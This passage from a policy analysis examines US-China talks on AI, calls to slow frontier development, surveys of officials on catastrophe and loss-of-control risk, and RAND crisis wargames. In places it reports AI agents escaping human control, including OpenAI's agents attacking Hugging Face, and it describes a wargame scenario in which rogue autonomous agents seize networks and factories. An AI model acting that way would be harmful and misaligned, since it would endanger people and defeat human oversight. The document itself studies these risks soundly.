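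Six days later the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' rental of American computing power abroad. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later, on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The meeting produced three differing accounts of what they had agreed on AI.

- Trump told NBC that both had a strong interest in super intelligence and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He added that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).
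- Xi, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), said the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control.
- Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in any military decision that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

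No written statement from the meeting mentions the military understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Its scope is also unclear, because Bessent referred to "any" military decision and then to "major" actions in the same sentence. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. If only the operation needed approval, a commander could authorize an offensive and let software choose the targets. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

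If the understanding is real, it covers far more than nuclear weapons and would restrict a use of AI that armies want. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces hope to use AI to make decisions faster than their adversaries. A rule that kept people in those decisions would slow them somewhat. But the evidence that Beijing accepted such a rule is one American official's account of a private conversation. The Lima statement is better evidence because both governments put it in writing, but its promise is narrower.

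The presidents' conversation seems to have replaced the exchange promised for November. Two days beforehand, the governments had not announced a separate date for that exchange, and the accounts published afterwards describe no other session. Those accounts also mention no threshold for incidents, named contact or exchange of testing methods. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that the talks brought no major breakthrough and that the White House had not yet published its own account.

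Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. About two weeks beforehand, Trump told Fox News that Xi would come, according to the Russian newspaper report *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (AiF, 2026). AI will compete for attention there with tariff cuts still under negotiation and a trade truce that expires in January.

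### Warnings, uses and pace

Officials and reporters use "cooperation on AI" to mean three kinds of agreement, and only the third would be the mutual restraint that matters for the AI race.

| Kind of agreement | What the governments have agreed | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing warnings | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents (September 2026) | Written by both, but without thresholds or staff |
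| Limiting particular uses | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons (November 2024) | Written by both |
| | A protocol to keep advanced models from terrorists (May 2026) | Announced by Bessent |
| | Human involvement in major military action (November 2026) | Announced by Bessent, absent from the Chinese account |
| Slowing development | Nothing | None |

Progress on one issue does not automatically lead to progress on the next. A ban on autonomous attacks leaves each government free to train more capable models, and Bessent presented that as an advantage. He said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and said in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead.

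A steady flow of incident reports from the other side could matter indirectly, by raising a government's estimate of the danger enough to change its choice. Reports from a rival with a reason to hide its failures would be especially persuasive. Triolo thought the channel would last only if both sides protected the sensitive information in it, because a report on an escaped agent also reveals what the agent can do.

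### The calls to pace AI

Calls to slow AI development in 2026 came mostly from AI developers themselves. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed itself to the first, the only step it could take alone. Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk endorsed the essay, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

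Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had also warned that AI could kill all humans when he resigned that month. NDTV reported that he left before his shares had vested. Giving up money makes his fear more credible than a chief executive's essay, though he is only one person. In November Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. VOA reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared his essay and called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development.

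Trump first responded that AI needed only one guardrail, a strong and smart president, according to Axios' *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). After his September meeting with Xi, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, Reuters reported in The Straits Times. Mills quotes him as intending to leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", with the Justice Department as the main safeguard. In Shenzhen, on the day he told NBC that he and Xi favoured minimum guardrails, he called the technology "almost completely good", said that people had to watch it carefully, and promised to oppose "any form of globalist regulation".

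He made one concession to the worries behind the calls, the voluntary accord of 29 September on companies' internal controls, but its terms do not include slowing down.

Beijing did not accept the invitation either. In the week of Amodei's essay, the Foreign Ministry repeated that China gives development and security equal emphasis, and the Global Times called the proposal a "Cold War" tactic. This response is hard to reconcile with Vice Premier Ding's condemnation of "reckless competition" at Davos in 2025, because an American developer was now proposing less of it. But a pause that begins when American companies are ahead could keep them ahead, so a Chinese official might distrust the proposal while believing all its claims about the danger. The Global Times also often publishes polemics, and its editorials are a poor guide to what negotiators would accept.

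Of the three governments, only the EU's leadership publicly agreed that frontier AI development should slow down, and the EU has the least power to slow it.

### Would both stop if each could check the other?

People who think so can explain everything the two governments have done. Both leaders say that AI must stay under human control, and both chose in the same year to set up a channel for communicating about accidents. On this view, the race continues because neither government could safely slow down first. The two governments are also developing some of what a stricter agreement would need, such as incident reports, shared testing methods and technical staff who know their counterparts. Sisson, who expected no breakthrough in November, thought even a modest agreement could be the basis for later cooperation.

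In September, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, came close to ranking mutual restraint above unilateral advantage. He said "fairness" between China and the United States meant rejecting zero-sum games and "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*. But he was talking about the whole relationship, not AI specifically, and the country that is behind gives up little by renouncing such an advantage.

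Imperfect inspection could be enough for this account to work. Suppose a government in a Prisoner's Dilemma values a unilateral lead at 100, mutual restraint at 70, an open race at 30 and trailing at 0, all invented numbers. If it cheats on an agreement, it gets an open race if inspectors catch it in time and the lead if they don't. With a probability *d* of being caught in time, cheating is worth 30*d* + 100(1 − *d*). That is less than 70 once *d* is above 3/7, or about 43%, so inspectors who caught half of all attempts in time would be enough.

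Inspections would not satisfy a government that prefers an open race to an agreement that both sides keep. If distrust were the main obstacle, one would also expect governments to bring up inspections, or at least to ask for experts to study them. But verification is missing from both September lists, from the reports of Bessent's speech and from the published accounts of Shenzhen.

### Would one side rather lead than keep a bargain?

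The evidence on Washington is fairly direct. Trump gave the loss of American leadership as his reason for rejecting guardrails. He did not say that China would cheat, and his objection would stand even if inspectors could see every data centre in China. Berkowitz reports that Trump has called beating China the main thing that matters in the AI race. The chip rule of 16 November also suggests this priority.

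Bessent led the work on the incident channel, and his department also helped draft the new chip restrictions, according to The Straits Times. Rival offices therefore do not explain why Washington both cooperates and competes with China. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told the newspaper that the summit would not change Washington's fundamental choice of strategic competition. If Chinese negotiators agree with him, they will treat any American offer of restraint as a way to protect a US lead.

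There is less evidence about Beijing, which has no lead to defend and has never said how it would behave if it had one. Its refusal of Nvidia's chips suggests that being first in AI is not its only aim.

A government can prefer winning the AI race to mutual restraint and still agree to restraint. It will refuse if it prefers an open race, which it might lose, to restraint, and a country that is ahead may well do so. Suppose both governments value winning at 100, losing at 0 and mutual restraint at 70, and the danger of racing subtracts 5 (these numbers are also invented). If Washington gives itself an 80% chance of winning, the race is worth 75 to it, so it refuses a cap. If Beijing gives itself a 50% chance, the race is worth 45 to it, so it would sign. Their decisions differ only because they rate their chances of winning differently.

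In this example, Washington would change its answer if its estimated chance fell below 75%. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the United States has an advantage but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes talks on cooperation harder. He thought the modest results of September might be near the limit of what the relationship allows. On these numbers, a narrower gap would make Washington more willing to sign, while growing confidence would make Beijing less willing, so they might both be willing for only a short period.

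Bessent called the American lead in AI the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. An official who values the lead for that reason might give up some of it for an agreement that also protected the country, but one who wants American dominance for its own sake would not. Trump's statements fit the desire for dominance better, though he says different things to different audiences and changes his mind about chips.

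### The offer nobody has made

The talks may not show how either government ranks AI outcomes and risks, because neither has had to answer a workable offer of mutual limits. Amodei spoke for a company, Ansari is one legislator in the opposition party, and von der Leyen governs neither country. No published American or Chinese document proposes that both countries cap training runs, delay a class of models or admit each other's inspectors. Trump has therefore refused domestic rules and global institutions in general terms, but he has not had to refuse a specific limit that would bind China equally.

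This accurately describes the public record, although the presidents may have discussed more in private than their staff released. It is less convincing as a reason to suspend judgment, because each government could have made an offer and decided not to. Trump's general refusals also help explain the silence, since a Chinese leader risks embarrassment by proposing something the American president has already said he will not permit.

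Beijing's silence is the more puzzling of the two. Because China is behind, it would be expected to propose a general slowdown first, if only to put Washington on the defensive. It has long used this tactic with nuclear weapons, pledging not to use them first and regularly inviting other nuclear powers to make the same promise. Beijing may fear that a cap would freeze China in second place, that verification would bring foreign inspectors into its data centres, or that its own companies would suffer. Any of these fears would be a reason to prefer the race to at least some kinds of restraint.

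A Chinese proposal for a cap without inspections would therefore reveal little, and so would an American proposal that preserved the current gap in computing power. An offer would reveal more if it required the government making it to give something up even when the other side was honest. For Washington, that might mean including chip exports in the deal, and for Beijing, opening its largest data centres to inspection before American companies had agreed to slow down.

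## Surveys of officials and foreign policy experts

Neither government has had to respond to an offer that would reveal how it ranks AI outcomes, but researchers can survey the people who staff and advise governments. Survey answers are stated preferences, and like speeches they don't require anyone to give anything up. They are probably more candid than speeches, because rivals and voters can't see who gave them. Researchers can also ask about beliefs and values separately, whereas a law or a budget reflects both at once.

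The most useful survey covers only Americans. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 people with national security experience for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. They invited 350 people and collected answers between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of the respondents, 87% were serving or had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. Respondents included former under secretaries, retired generals and senior staff of the National Security Council.

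The team recruited respondents through its own contacts, asked them to suggest others and offered each respondent $150. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that this may overrepresent people who already consider AI an important policy issue. The Future of Life Institute, which funded the work, had published its call to prohibit superintelligence six months before the survey opened. According to IST, the authors alone are responsible for the analysis, and two of the four work for the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert judgement. The funder's position is more likely to have influenced the choice of questions and headlines than the answers.

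### The risk and the limit

The team asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. It also asked what chance of a catastrophe would be tolerable in exchange for leading the world in AI, given the wealth and power that would bring. In the foreword, IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, and the retired general Jack Shanahan trace the idea to the physicist Arthur Compton, who in 1942 had to estimate the odds that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere and then decide whether to go on.

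The probability is a belief, and the acceptable limit is a value judgment. In the invented example at the start, governments A and B both raced, although they differed greatly in how bad they considered a catastrophe. Their policies didn't show this difference, but their answers to these two questions would have.

The two answers together also show what might change someone's mind. Suppose one official puts the risk at 3% and accepts at most 1%, while another puts it at 15% and accepts up to 10% (these figures are also invented). Both think the risk is too high. If a convincing study then showed that the risk was 2%, the second official would support the race, but the first would still object.

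Only 56 of the 111 respondents gave concrete answers for both the level of risk and their own limit. Of these, 25 (45%) put the risk in a higher range than their limit, nine (16%) put it in the same range, and 22 (39%) put it in a lower one. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), gives a headline figure of 61%, which combines the 25 with the nine. Those nine might be on either side of their limit, because respondents chose ranges instead of exact numbers. The survey report claims in three places that most respondents put the risk above their limit, but by its own count 25 of the 56 did, which is 23% of all 111 respondents. Even in a random sample of 56, the gap between 25 and 22 would be too small to mean much.

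The limits are more informative than the headline. The threshold formula in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* can be used to estimate roughly, from each limit, how bad the respondent thinks a catastrophe would be compared with how good leadership would be.

| Highest acceptable risk | Share of respondents | Implied harm of a catastrophe, relative to the value of leading |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 35% | More than 99 times |
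| 1% to 5% | About 15% (the remainder) | 19 to 99 times |
| 5% to 20% | 14% | 4 to 19 times |
| 20% or more | 12% | 4 times or less |
| Too uncertain to say | 24% | None |

Respondents did not do this arithmetic, and some may have chosen "below 1%" just to show how seriously they took the subject. Still, the values of the people at the two ends differ by a factor of about 25 or more, and better evidence about the danger would not settle that disagreement.

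The question about probability covers all AI catastrophes by 2050, but a government deciding whether to slow down needs to know how much slowing down would reduce the risk. A respondent who puts the risk at 8% and the limit at 5% might still think that most of the 8% would come from China or from criminals whatever Washington did. The question about the limit doesn't specify what would happen if the United States gave up leadership, so the same person could give a low limit when picturing mutual restraint and a much higher one when picturing China in the lead. The answers are therefore better evidence of whether practitioners would accept mutual restraint in place of a lead than of whether they would rather race than trail.

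### How likely is loss of control?

Respondents also estimated the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33%, the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, and 87% of respondents gave at least 10%. In its press release, IST presented the median as a share of respondents, reporting that 33% expected this to happen. The survey report does not give the share who thought it more likely than not, but it must be between a quarter and a half, since a quarter of respondents gave 75% or more and half gave 33% or less. According to *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026), the survey's lead author said at the launch event that respondents were "very confident" that AI would escape human control, but the answers are too spread out to support that.

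Respondents considered a catastrophe much less likely than loss of control. About 40% put the chance of 10 million deaths by 2050 at 5% or more, and 26% put it at 10% or more. Someone who put the chance of loss of control at 33% and of a catastrophe at just under 5% would expect fewer than one in six losses of control to kill 10 million people. Respondents may have been imagining something close to what researchers call "bounded" loss of control, which people can still end, although IST's press release describes a scenario with no way to regain control. They may also never have compared their two answers.

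These estimates allow a check on the race models, which borrow their probabilities from AI researchers. Researchers' median estimates for extinction are often about 5%, but most of IST's respondents put AI-driven extinction within 50 years below 1%. The gap matters in two of the models:

- In the model by Roussel and colleagues, cutting the risk from 15% to 1% more than doubles how bad a catastrophe has to be before a moratorium can be stable.
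- In Aarne and Petrie's model, cutting the risk from 10% to 1% lowers the chance of winning at which cheating on an agreement pays, from 74% to 67%.

Governments that think like these practitioners would therefore be harder to hold to an agreement than governments in the models. Respondents' median guess for when AI would have human-level knowledge and intelligence in every field was 2032. In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, restraint is also harder to sustain when AGI seems close.

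AI experts seem at least as worried as IST's respondents, even though IST's sample probably leans towards people interested in AI risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. The survey defined a catastrophe as one that kills more than a tenth of humanity, or over 800 million people, about 80 times IST's threshold of 10 million deaths. The same experts would presumably give higher odds for IST's threshold, since any disaster that kills 800 million people also passes it.

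### Misuse first

When respondents ranked AI's threats to American national security, 72% placed adversarial misuse in their top three and 51% placed automated disinformation there. Security flaws in AI systems and the gradual surrender of human agency to AI tied at 39%. American laws and documents also give misuse more attention than loss of control. The same respondents gave loss of control a median probability of 33%, so their ranking does not come from a belief that it is impossible.

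The "adversarial misuse" option gave AI-enabled biological and cyber weapons as examples, and these weapons could come from a terrorist cell or from the Chinese armed forces. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues add that respondents worried about adversaries' AI eroding American technological superiority. So the 72% includes both people who would work with Beijing against terrorists and people who saw Beijing as the adversary.

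The ranking of military risks separates these concerns better. Respondents worried most about AI speeding up operations beyond what human commanders can control. Weapons that kill without human authorisation came second, and the loss of American technological superiority to an adversary's AI came third. This is some evidence that practitioners worry more about losing human control of weapons than about losing relative advantage. However, the team showed everyone the options in the same order, and people tend to favour options near the top of a list.

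### Speed, safety and arms control

On the trade-off between the speed of AI development and safety, 38% of respondents chose "balanced", 32% favoured safety and 29% favoured speed. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe this as a slight skew towards caution, though the gap of three percentage points is about three people. But 12% strongly prioritised safety, while only 2% strongly prioritised speed. Like Beijing's "equal weight" for development and security, "balanced" doesn't show which goal a respondent would give up.

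Few respondents shared the view, stated in the Department of War's January strategy, that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment. The published results do not separate officials who served under Trump from those who served under earlier presidents, so their difference from the strategy may be due more to who answered the survey than to disagreement within the present administration.

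The team also asked a question more relevant to the race between AI companies. Respondents chose which of four kinds of AI system should have priority, with each kind either general or narrow in purpose and having either high or low autonomy. Only 10% chose general-purpose systems with high autonomy, which is roughly what the leading companies are trying to build. Between 22% and 28% chose each of the other three. But declining to prioritise a technology is a much weaker position than agreeing to limit it. The same person might want the government to fund narrow systems while companies build the general ones.

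Support for agreements was broader. Asked whether the United States should pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, 61% said yes, 10% said no and 17% were uncertain. Most of the 14 people who chose "other" gave conditional support, for example if someone could find a way to enforce the agreement. Particular limits were popular too:

- 96% wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons.
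- 70% wanted to stop AI from starting military actions that could escalate a conflict between states.
- 56% wanted to ban lethal autonomous weapons that act without human authorisation.

Practitioners would therefore largely support the understanding on human involvement in major military action that Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit. They would be less supportive of a rule requiring a person to approve every strike. None of these limits applies to training more capable models, so a practitioner could support all of them and still want to win the AI race.

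Respondents also had less confidence in international coordination than in any other way to reduce catastrophic risk, with 44% confident in it. Testing and evaluation ranked first, at 74% or 79% (the survey report gives different figures on different pages). The low rating for coordination could reflect the Stag Hunt problem of confidence, in which someone wants an agreement with Beijing but doubts it will succeed, and so puts effort into testing at home. It could also come from respondents who wanted a lead for its own sake, and the rating alone can't show which explanation is right.

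In written answers about the main opportunity AI offers, most respondents described preventing conflict through early warning, international norms and red lines. One argued that "preventing a conflict is orders of magnitude cheaper than fighting one". A vocal minority saw the real advantage in American primacy. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that the answers divided along professional lines, which is consistent with the American government having no single ranking. A president might therefore hear a different ranking depending on which profession gave most of the advice.

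### Desirable, but unlikely

There is less European evidence, and it is older. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a "Policy Delphi" run in mid-2024. In this method, experts answer several rounds of questionnaires without knowing who else is taking part, and the researchers use each round to design the next. They invited 203 people, and 29 took part. Each round included only five policymakers, from the European Commission and Parliament.

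The researchers asked separately how likely and how desirable certain developments were. IST used a similar pairing, but with beliefs about danger instead of politics. Eighteen of 21 experts wanted robust global AI governance by the end of the decade, but only six of 22 thought it likely. They were less united about severe limits on larger and more capable models for safety reasons. Ten of 21 called such limits desirable, six were neutral and five called them undesirable. At most three of 22 expected them.

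About half of the group wanted those limits, the closest item in the study to mutual restraint, but hardly anyone in the group came from industry. When 22 experts chose up to three risks to democratic societies, 12 named the concentration of power in AI companies, ten disinformation and five the safety of advanced systems. Concern about advanced AI was therefore not the main reason for wanting regulation. One respondent wanted to "extract Europe from the AI race mentality", and several preferred public computing infrastructure to European AI giants. The first round closed months before Draghi's report, so the answers are a poor guide to European opinion after the EU put more emphasis on competitiveness.

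American foreign policy experts are similarly pessimistic about common rules. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, surveyed members of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and of partner institutes abroad. Between 30 April and 16 June 2026, they received 362 responses, 237 of which covered every section. Of those who gave a location, 84% were in North America.

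Respondents predicted the state of AI governance in 2035 on a scale from full fragmentation, where each major country has its own rules, to full coherence (100), where all follow common, enforced rules. The median was 29, and more than 80% of respondents answered below 50. A plurality thought the most likely way to start a binding multilateral agreement was with one between Washington and Beijing.

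Brandt and Segal asked experts what they expected, not what they wanted, so the results cannot show how anyone ranks the outcomes. They are still relevant to trust. With the invented Stag Hunt values used earlier, a government should hold back only if it is at least 75% sure that its rival will. Officials who share these experts' doubts about common rules would be far less sure than that, and would race even if they preferred mutual restraint to every other outcome.

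About 43% of respondents thought a binding treaty would concentrate frontier AI in fewer hands, which could leave Europe safer but more dependent. And 54% expected dozens of states and other actors to be able to build frontier systems by 2035. If they are right, a deal between two governments would cover a shrinking share of the important developers.

More than 70% of respondents thought a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent, and 9% expected it to have little effect. In the summer of 2026, a month after the survey closed, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and within three months the United States and China had agreed on a channel for AI incidents. The forecast remains largely untested, because nobody died in the attack and the channel is far from a set of common rules.

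Experts consider action by a single government more likely. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute survey gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after that survey closed, the US government used export controls to suspend foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not qualify under the survey question because Anthropic had already released the models. The order also kept the models available to Americans, so it is compatible with the United States wanting a unilateral lead.

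### A year of changing minds

Only one of these surveys asked the same questions twice. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected officials of American counties, towns and townships in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 504 in 2023, after the release. CivicPulse, a nonprofit that polls local and state officials, drew random samples, so these are the only results that describe officials beyond those surveyed with some reliability.

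The share of officials who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. Over the same period, the share who expected AI's long-term effects to be positive fell from 37% to 22%, while the share who expected them to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. Both shifts are consistent with officials having changed their beliefs about AI, but the researchers cannot rule out other causes.

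Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers about most of AI's risks and benefits, but Democrats consistently favored regulation more. This suggests that the parties have different values, although they may instead disagree about whether government regulation works. An alarming event could therefore raise both parties' estimates of the danger without bringing their policies closer together.

Local officials don't decide on chip exports or negotiate with Beijing, and 52% to 54% said they didn't feel informed enough to make decisions about AI. 56% expected AI to make a war between great powers more likely, and 24% did not know. Their answers show how quickly elected politicians can change their minds after a visible event, but give little evidence of whether they would prefer a lead over China or mutual restraint.

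IST surveyed its practitioners only once, and the survey closed just before the public learned of the Hugging Face attack. Tkeshelashvili said in the press release that she was sure the incidents would have influenced the results. If IST repeats the two questions on risk and finds that estimates rose while limits stayed the same, that would be good evidence that the incidents changed beliefs and not values.

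### Students in place of officials

No comparable survey of Chinese officials seems to be public. The nearest substitute is a survey of students at Tsinghua University and Peking University, which train much of China's elite. Corvino and Li (2024) collected 1,028 valid responses in April 2024 through online platforms open only to each university's students, and reported the results in *Survey*, an article for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation.

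Corvino and Li asked the students whether they would support a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems, a question very close to one about mutual restraint. About 35% agreed and 43% disagreed. In an American poll that Corvino and Li cite, 58% to 61% of respondents supported a pause on certain kinds of AI development. However, 85.3% of the students wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI, and 60.7% disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States.

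These answers resemble Beijing's official position, which favours rules and cooperation but not slower development. The students may have opposed a pause because they saw little danger in AI. Only 17% thought it might threaten the human race, and 80% expected it to do more good than harm. People with those beliefs could oppose a pause even if they strongly wanted to avoid a catastrophe. But the survey did not measure how much risk the students would accept, so a high tolerance for risk could also explain their opposition.

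The students may also not have felt free to answer honestly. To collect a payment of up to 20 yuan, they had to submit their WeChat IDs, which can identify them. Corvino and Li note that the large majorities for regulation and for cooperation match the government's preferences. The students may have become more worried since the survey, which predates China's first official framework on loss of control, the escapes of AI agents and Xi's warning in Shanghai.

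The samples differ most in how many people in them could influence a national decision.

| Survey | Respondents | How the researchers found them | Serving national or EU officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | 111 American practitioners | Professional contacts and their suggestions | Number not published |
| Brandt and Segal | 362 foreign policy experts | Members of the Council and partner institutes | About 28 of the 232 who described themselves |
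| Hatz and colleagues | 524 and 504 local American officials | Random samples | None |
| Ojanen and colleagues | 29 European experts | Invitations to 203 people | At most five policymakers per round |
| Corvino and Li | 1,028 Chinese students | University platforms | None |

According to Mauro, one of IST's partners at the Forecasting Research Institute said at the launch event that many of the 111 respondents were still in government. Without a number, readers can't tell whether serving officials answered differently from former ones. Former officials may speak more freely, but they no longer read classified assessments of Chinese AI and don't report to the current president.

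The students are weaker stand-ins for Chinese leaders than the Soviet stand-ins Plous used in the 1980s, because few of them will reach senior posts for decades. Plous also asked people to estimate what the superpowers' leaders wanted. The surveys from 2022 to 2026 report estimates of AI's danger, opinions on regulation and forecasts of treaties, but none reports a ranking of the four outcomes, or American or Chinese estimates of how either country's leaders would rank them.

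## How officials choose in simulated AI crises

Players in a crisis exercise have a couple of hours to recommend a course of action, and choosing one may rule out another. This makes the trade-off between speed and safety explicit, which strategy documents rarely do, whereas survey respondents can favour both. Few organisers have published what players in AI exercises chose. The best-documented exercises come from RAND, and in most of them the players act as American officials.

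### Races in Intelligence Rising

Researchers at Wichita State University, Cambridge and elsewhere developed Intelligence Rising, a strategy game about the future of AI. Typically, four teams play governments, such as the United States and China, and leading technology companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years.

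The teams usually raced. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports the developers' finding that companies stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to deter bids for dominance, but it evidently did not stop the leader in the games that ended in an attack. The developers concluded that races are destabilising and that international cooperation is crucial for reducing catastrophic risks.

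These are facilitators' impressions, and "sometimes" could mean three games out of 43 or fifteen.

### When China moves first

RAND's "Day After" exercises give 10 to 16 people two hours to respond to an imagined AI crisis. In most of the published exercises, the players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president in an emergency. A facilitator playing the national security adviser leads them through two turns, and the crisis usually gets worse in the second. The players discuss options prepared by their imaginary staff and recommend what the president should do.

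The scenario closest to the choice between racing and restraint is Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes its two turns. In the first, players learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has reached AGI and asks the government for support.

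Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended countering China's progress or speeding up America's. Those who put safety risks first leaned towards an entente with China, even if the United States lost its advantage. Players often proposed more capital investment and looser energy regulation for AI companies, and some saw a case for giving the companies access to classified data.

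This disagreement was partly about whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Players who thought it would favoured more aggressive action, while those who doubted it had less reason to risk a crisis with China. Players wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether such an advantage would last. Predd and colleagues don't say how many players were in each camp, so the supporters of an entente could have been half the players or a handful.

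Two Moonshots could also show whether players' support for an entente depends on their side being behind. China seems about to take the lead in the first turn, and an American company claims the lead in the second. A player who wanted an entente in both turns would give better evidence of valuing mutual restraint than one who lost interest after the company's announcement.

Players in RAND's Cyber Surprise wargame leaned towards escalation. The newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes six sessions in 2025, some with former senior national security officials. In the scenario, American intelligence discovers that China has an AI system, LING MAO, that finds and repairs software flaws. As the flaws are patched, the United States starts to lose access to Chinese networks. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American banks, factories and telecommunications, and Taiwan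 suffers crippling disruption. The evidence points to Beijing but does not rule out a third party or an AI system beyond its operators' control.

Many players argued for sabotaging LING MAO or for using the United States' remaining access to Chinese networks before it vanished. Others raised the possibility of stealing the model. The Chinese system had first made China's own networks safer, but players saw a possible lasting shift in power. A government that considers falling behind the worst outcome can see a rival's better defences as reason enough to attack.

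The race models differ on several facts, including whether either government would sabotage the other's AI projects. Cyber Surprise is some evidence that Americans with relevant experience would consider it. RAND has since designed a game, Breakwater, to explore when rivals would attack each other's AI programmes. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) presents its findings from early plays as initial observations and hypotheses.

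In other games, the case for slowing down was based on concern about jobs. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026 by former officials, business and civil society leaders, and researchers from the United States, Europe and Asia. Players found "no easy answer" because adopting AI faster could worsen unrest at home and adopting it more slowly could mean losing ground to China.

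### When AI is the attacker

Robot Insurgency, the exercise with the fullest published account, centres on loss of control. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, report on four runs held over two months starting in spring 2025. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other organisations. One group had a single official among its 12 members, while all 11 members of another were officials.

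In the first turn, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. Players thought the best responses to the different suspects were incompatible. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war that called for an assertive response, including moves to pre-empt China in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks.

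An example with invented numbers shows how this uncertainty can divide people who want the same things. Suppose that an assertive response costs the United States 20 if China is guilty and 100 if rogue agents are, while cooperation costs 60 if China is guilty and 30 if it is not. With a probability *r* that China is guilty, the expected costs are

- 100 − 80*r* for an assertive response
- 30 + 30*r* for cooperation.

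Cooperation is the better choice until *r* reaches about 64%. An official who puts *r* at 50% and one who puts it at 80% will therefore give the president opposite advice, even though they value every outcome the same.

In the second turn, set a week later, players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack, are spreading through networks worldwide and have begun to seize factories. Players in all four groups then said that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital. This suggests that the earlier disagreement about China was mostly about who had attacked, not how much players valued good relations with Beijing.

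Players agreed to work with China after they saw proof that no government was behind the deaths in Los Angeles. The visible accident alone had not brought them to agreement. In Cyber Surprise, where the evidence pointed to Beijing and loss of control was only one possible explanation, many players wanted to escalate.

| Exercise | Games | Danger facing the players | What players did |
|---|---|---|---|
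| Intelligence Rising | 43 | A rival's lead | Usually raced, and sometimes attacked the leader |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | A rival's lead | Split between racing and an entente |
| Cyber Surprise | 6 | A rival's lead and attacks of uncertain origin | Many favoured sabotage |
| Robot Insurgency, first turn | 4 | An attack of unknown origin | Weighed confronting China against working with it |
| Robot Insurgency, second turn | 4 | Confirmed loss of control | Sought China's cooperation in all four games |

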